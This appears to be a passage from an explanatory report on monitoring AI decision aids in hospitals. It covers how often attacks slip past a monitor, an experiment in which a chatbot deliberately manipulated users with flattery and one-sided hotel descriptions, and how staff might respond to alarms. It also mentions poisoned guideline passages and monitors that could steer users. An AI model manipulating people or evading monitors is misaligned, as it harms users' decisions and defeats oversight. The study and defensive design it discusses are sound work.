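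Repeated attempts also help an attacker who learns nothing between them. A 22% chance of getting past the monitor becomes a 71% chance of getting past it at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.78⁵), unless someone investigates the first alarm.

A good result wouldn't prove that the monitor is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that such testing depends on the testers' skill and regularly fails to find weaknesses before release. Performance can also drop without an attacker. Yang's rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions overall but 52.9% in a collection from areas the rules did not target. The hospital would therefore have to repeat the test on its own cases, and again whenever it changes the aid or the monitor.

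### The AI Watchdog experiment

A correct alarm protects the patient only if it changes the decision. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings change people's decisions. In the August 2026 experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a presentation about social media. The chatbot tried to manipulate each person at ten planned points, for example with flattery or a one-sided description of two hotels. Each attempt led to a choice, and the researchers recorded how often people made the choice the chatbot was steering them toward.

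A separate language model monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked the person to reconsider. The researchers assigned 30 people at random to each of five groups:

| Group | Followed the steered advice | Manipulative messages people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
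| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference, reducing compliance by 18 percentage points. In the hotel example, half of the people without help chose the hotel with the higher price and lower rating, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Requiring a written reply was meant to make people think harder, but it had no detectable benefit. The two warning groups also did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply is harmful.

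The dismissable warning did not make people more aware of the manipulation. Those who received it flagged barely more messages than the group without help, and afterwards they rated the presence of manipulation at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5 in the group without help. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on awareness. Still, a hospital that judged its monitor by asking staff whether they had noticed manipulation might discard one that works.

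The compliance rate covers only the steered choices, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice. They easily could have, because many were false. In the group with dismissable warnings, the monitor raised an average of 4.1 alarms at points with no planned manipulation and missed 1.3 of the ten planned attempts. About two-thirds of its alarms were correct, but only because the chatbot planned to manipulate people in 10 of every 28 messages. If one message in 1,000 were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, only about 0.4% of alarms would be correct, and people might soon stop paying attention to them.

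The choices also had no real consequences, and nobody knows whether doctors would react the same way. The warning reduced compliance by a quarter (18/71.7). As a rough illustration, suppose doctors would have followed the advice in all 100 steered consultations. If a warning had the same relative effect on them, it would prevent about 20 of the 78 harmful decisions that the monitor flagged. The remaining 58 and the 22 that the monitor missed would leave about 80 harmful decisions.

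Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that a monitor can itself steer people. It comments on another system's advice while the person is reading, which makes it "a second layer of persuasion". In their experiment, the monitor changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. A drug company that owned such a monitor could make it raise doubts whenever the aid recommended a competitor's product. The researchers want independent auditors to check both the monitor and the aid. They also want the monitor to run on the user's own device, because it reads every message and could identify which users are easiest to influence.

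### What to do after an alarm

Ziosi and colleagues note that monitoring mainly detects and escalates problems, so it reduces risk only if someone responds in time. Besides issuing a warning, the hospital can block the advice, delay the decision, ask for a second opinion or temporarily stop using the aid.

| Response | Cost when the alarm is false | When time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the doctor | A few seconds, and some trust in later warnings | Quick, but easy to ignore |
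| Block this piece of advice | The doctor loses good advice | Quick, if the doctor can decide without it |
| Delay the decision | The patient waits | Dangerous in an emergency |
| Get a second opinion | A colleague's time | Depends on who is on duty |
| Work without the aid | Every patient loses its benefit | Slow, if staff are out of practice |

Blocking flagged answers can do more damage than the attacks. The earlier rates of correct decisions were 60% for a doctor working alone (an invented figure), 83% with good advice and 25% with steered advice. At those rates, blocking all 5,073 flagged answers would gain about 27 correct decisions in the steered cases (0.35 × 78) and lose about 1,150 in the clean ones (0.23 × 4,995). As before, blocking does more good than harm only if at least about 40% of alarms are real. The guided monitor comes close, at 39.6%, with the stricter threshold and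 1,000 steered consultations.

Blocking is easier to justify if the aid is less useful. If doctors with good advice were right only 70% of the time, blocking would do more good than harm once about 22% of alarms were real. A hospital might also reasonably block a possibly fatal dose on much weaker evidence. Poly and colleagues cite findings that alerts a doctor can't simply dismiss may reduce bad overrides, but they warn that hospitals must use such alerts carefully.

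A day's delay rarely matters for a loan or job application, but a trader or a patient with a stroke can't wait for an investigation. In urgent cases, the check has to happen before the decision comes up. A hospital could, for example, check its guideline library every night so that staff don't have to investigate a suspicious passage while a patient waits.

A second opinion helps most when it comes from someone with different evidence. A colleague who reads the same doctored referral letter may make the same mistake, but a call to the clinic that supposedly sent it could expose the forgery. At night there may be nobody to ask. At five minutes each, second opinions on the 5,073 alarms would take 423 hours of colleagues' time, so the hospital would probably reserve them for decisions that could cause serious harm.

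Working without the aid makes more sense once someone has confirmed an attack. If a pharmacist finds a false passage in the guideline library, every consultation that used it becomes suspect, and the base rate of attack among those consultations is far above 1 in 1,000. The hospital can remove the passage and review those cases while doctors keep using the aid for other patients. If the attacker has altered the model or its standing instructions, the hospital may have to switch off the whole aid. Doctors then need enough recent practice at deciding without it, which they will have only if the hospital has regularly required it.
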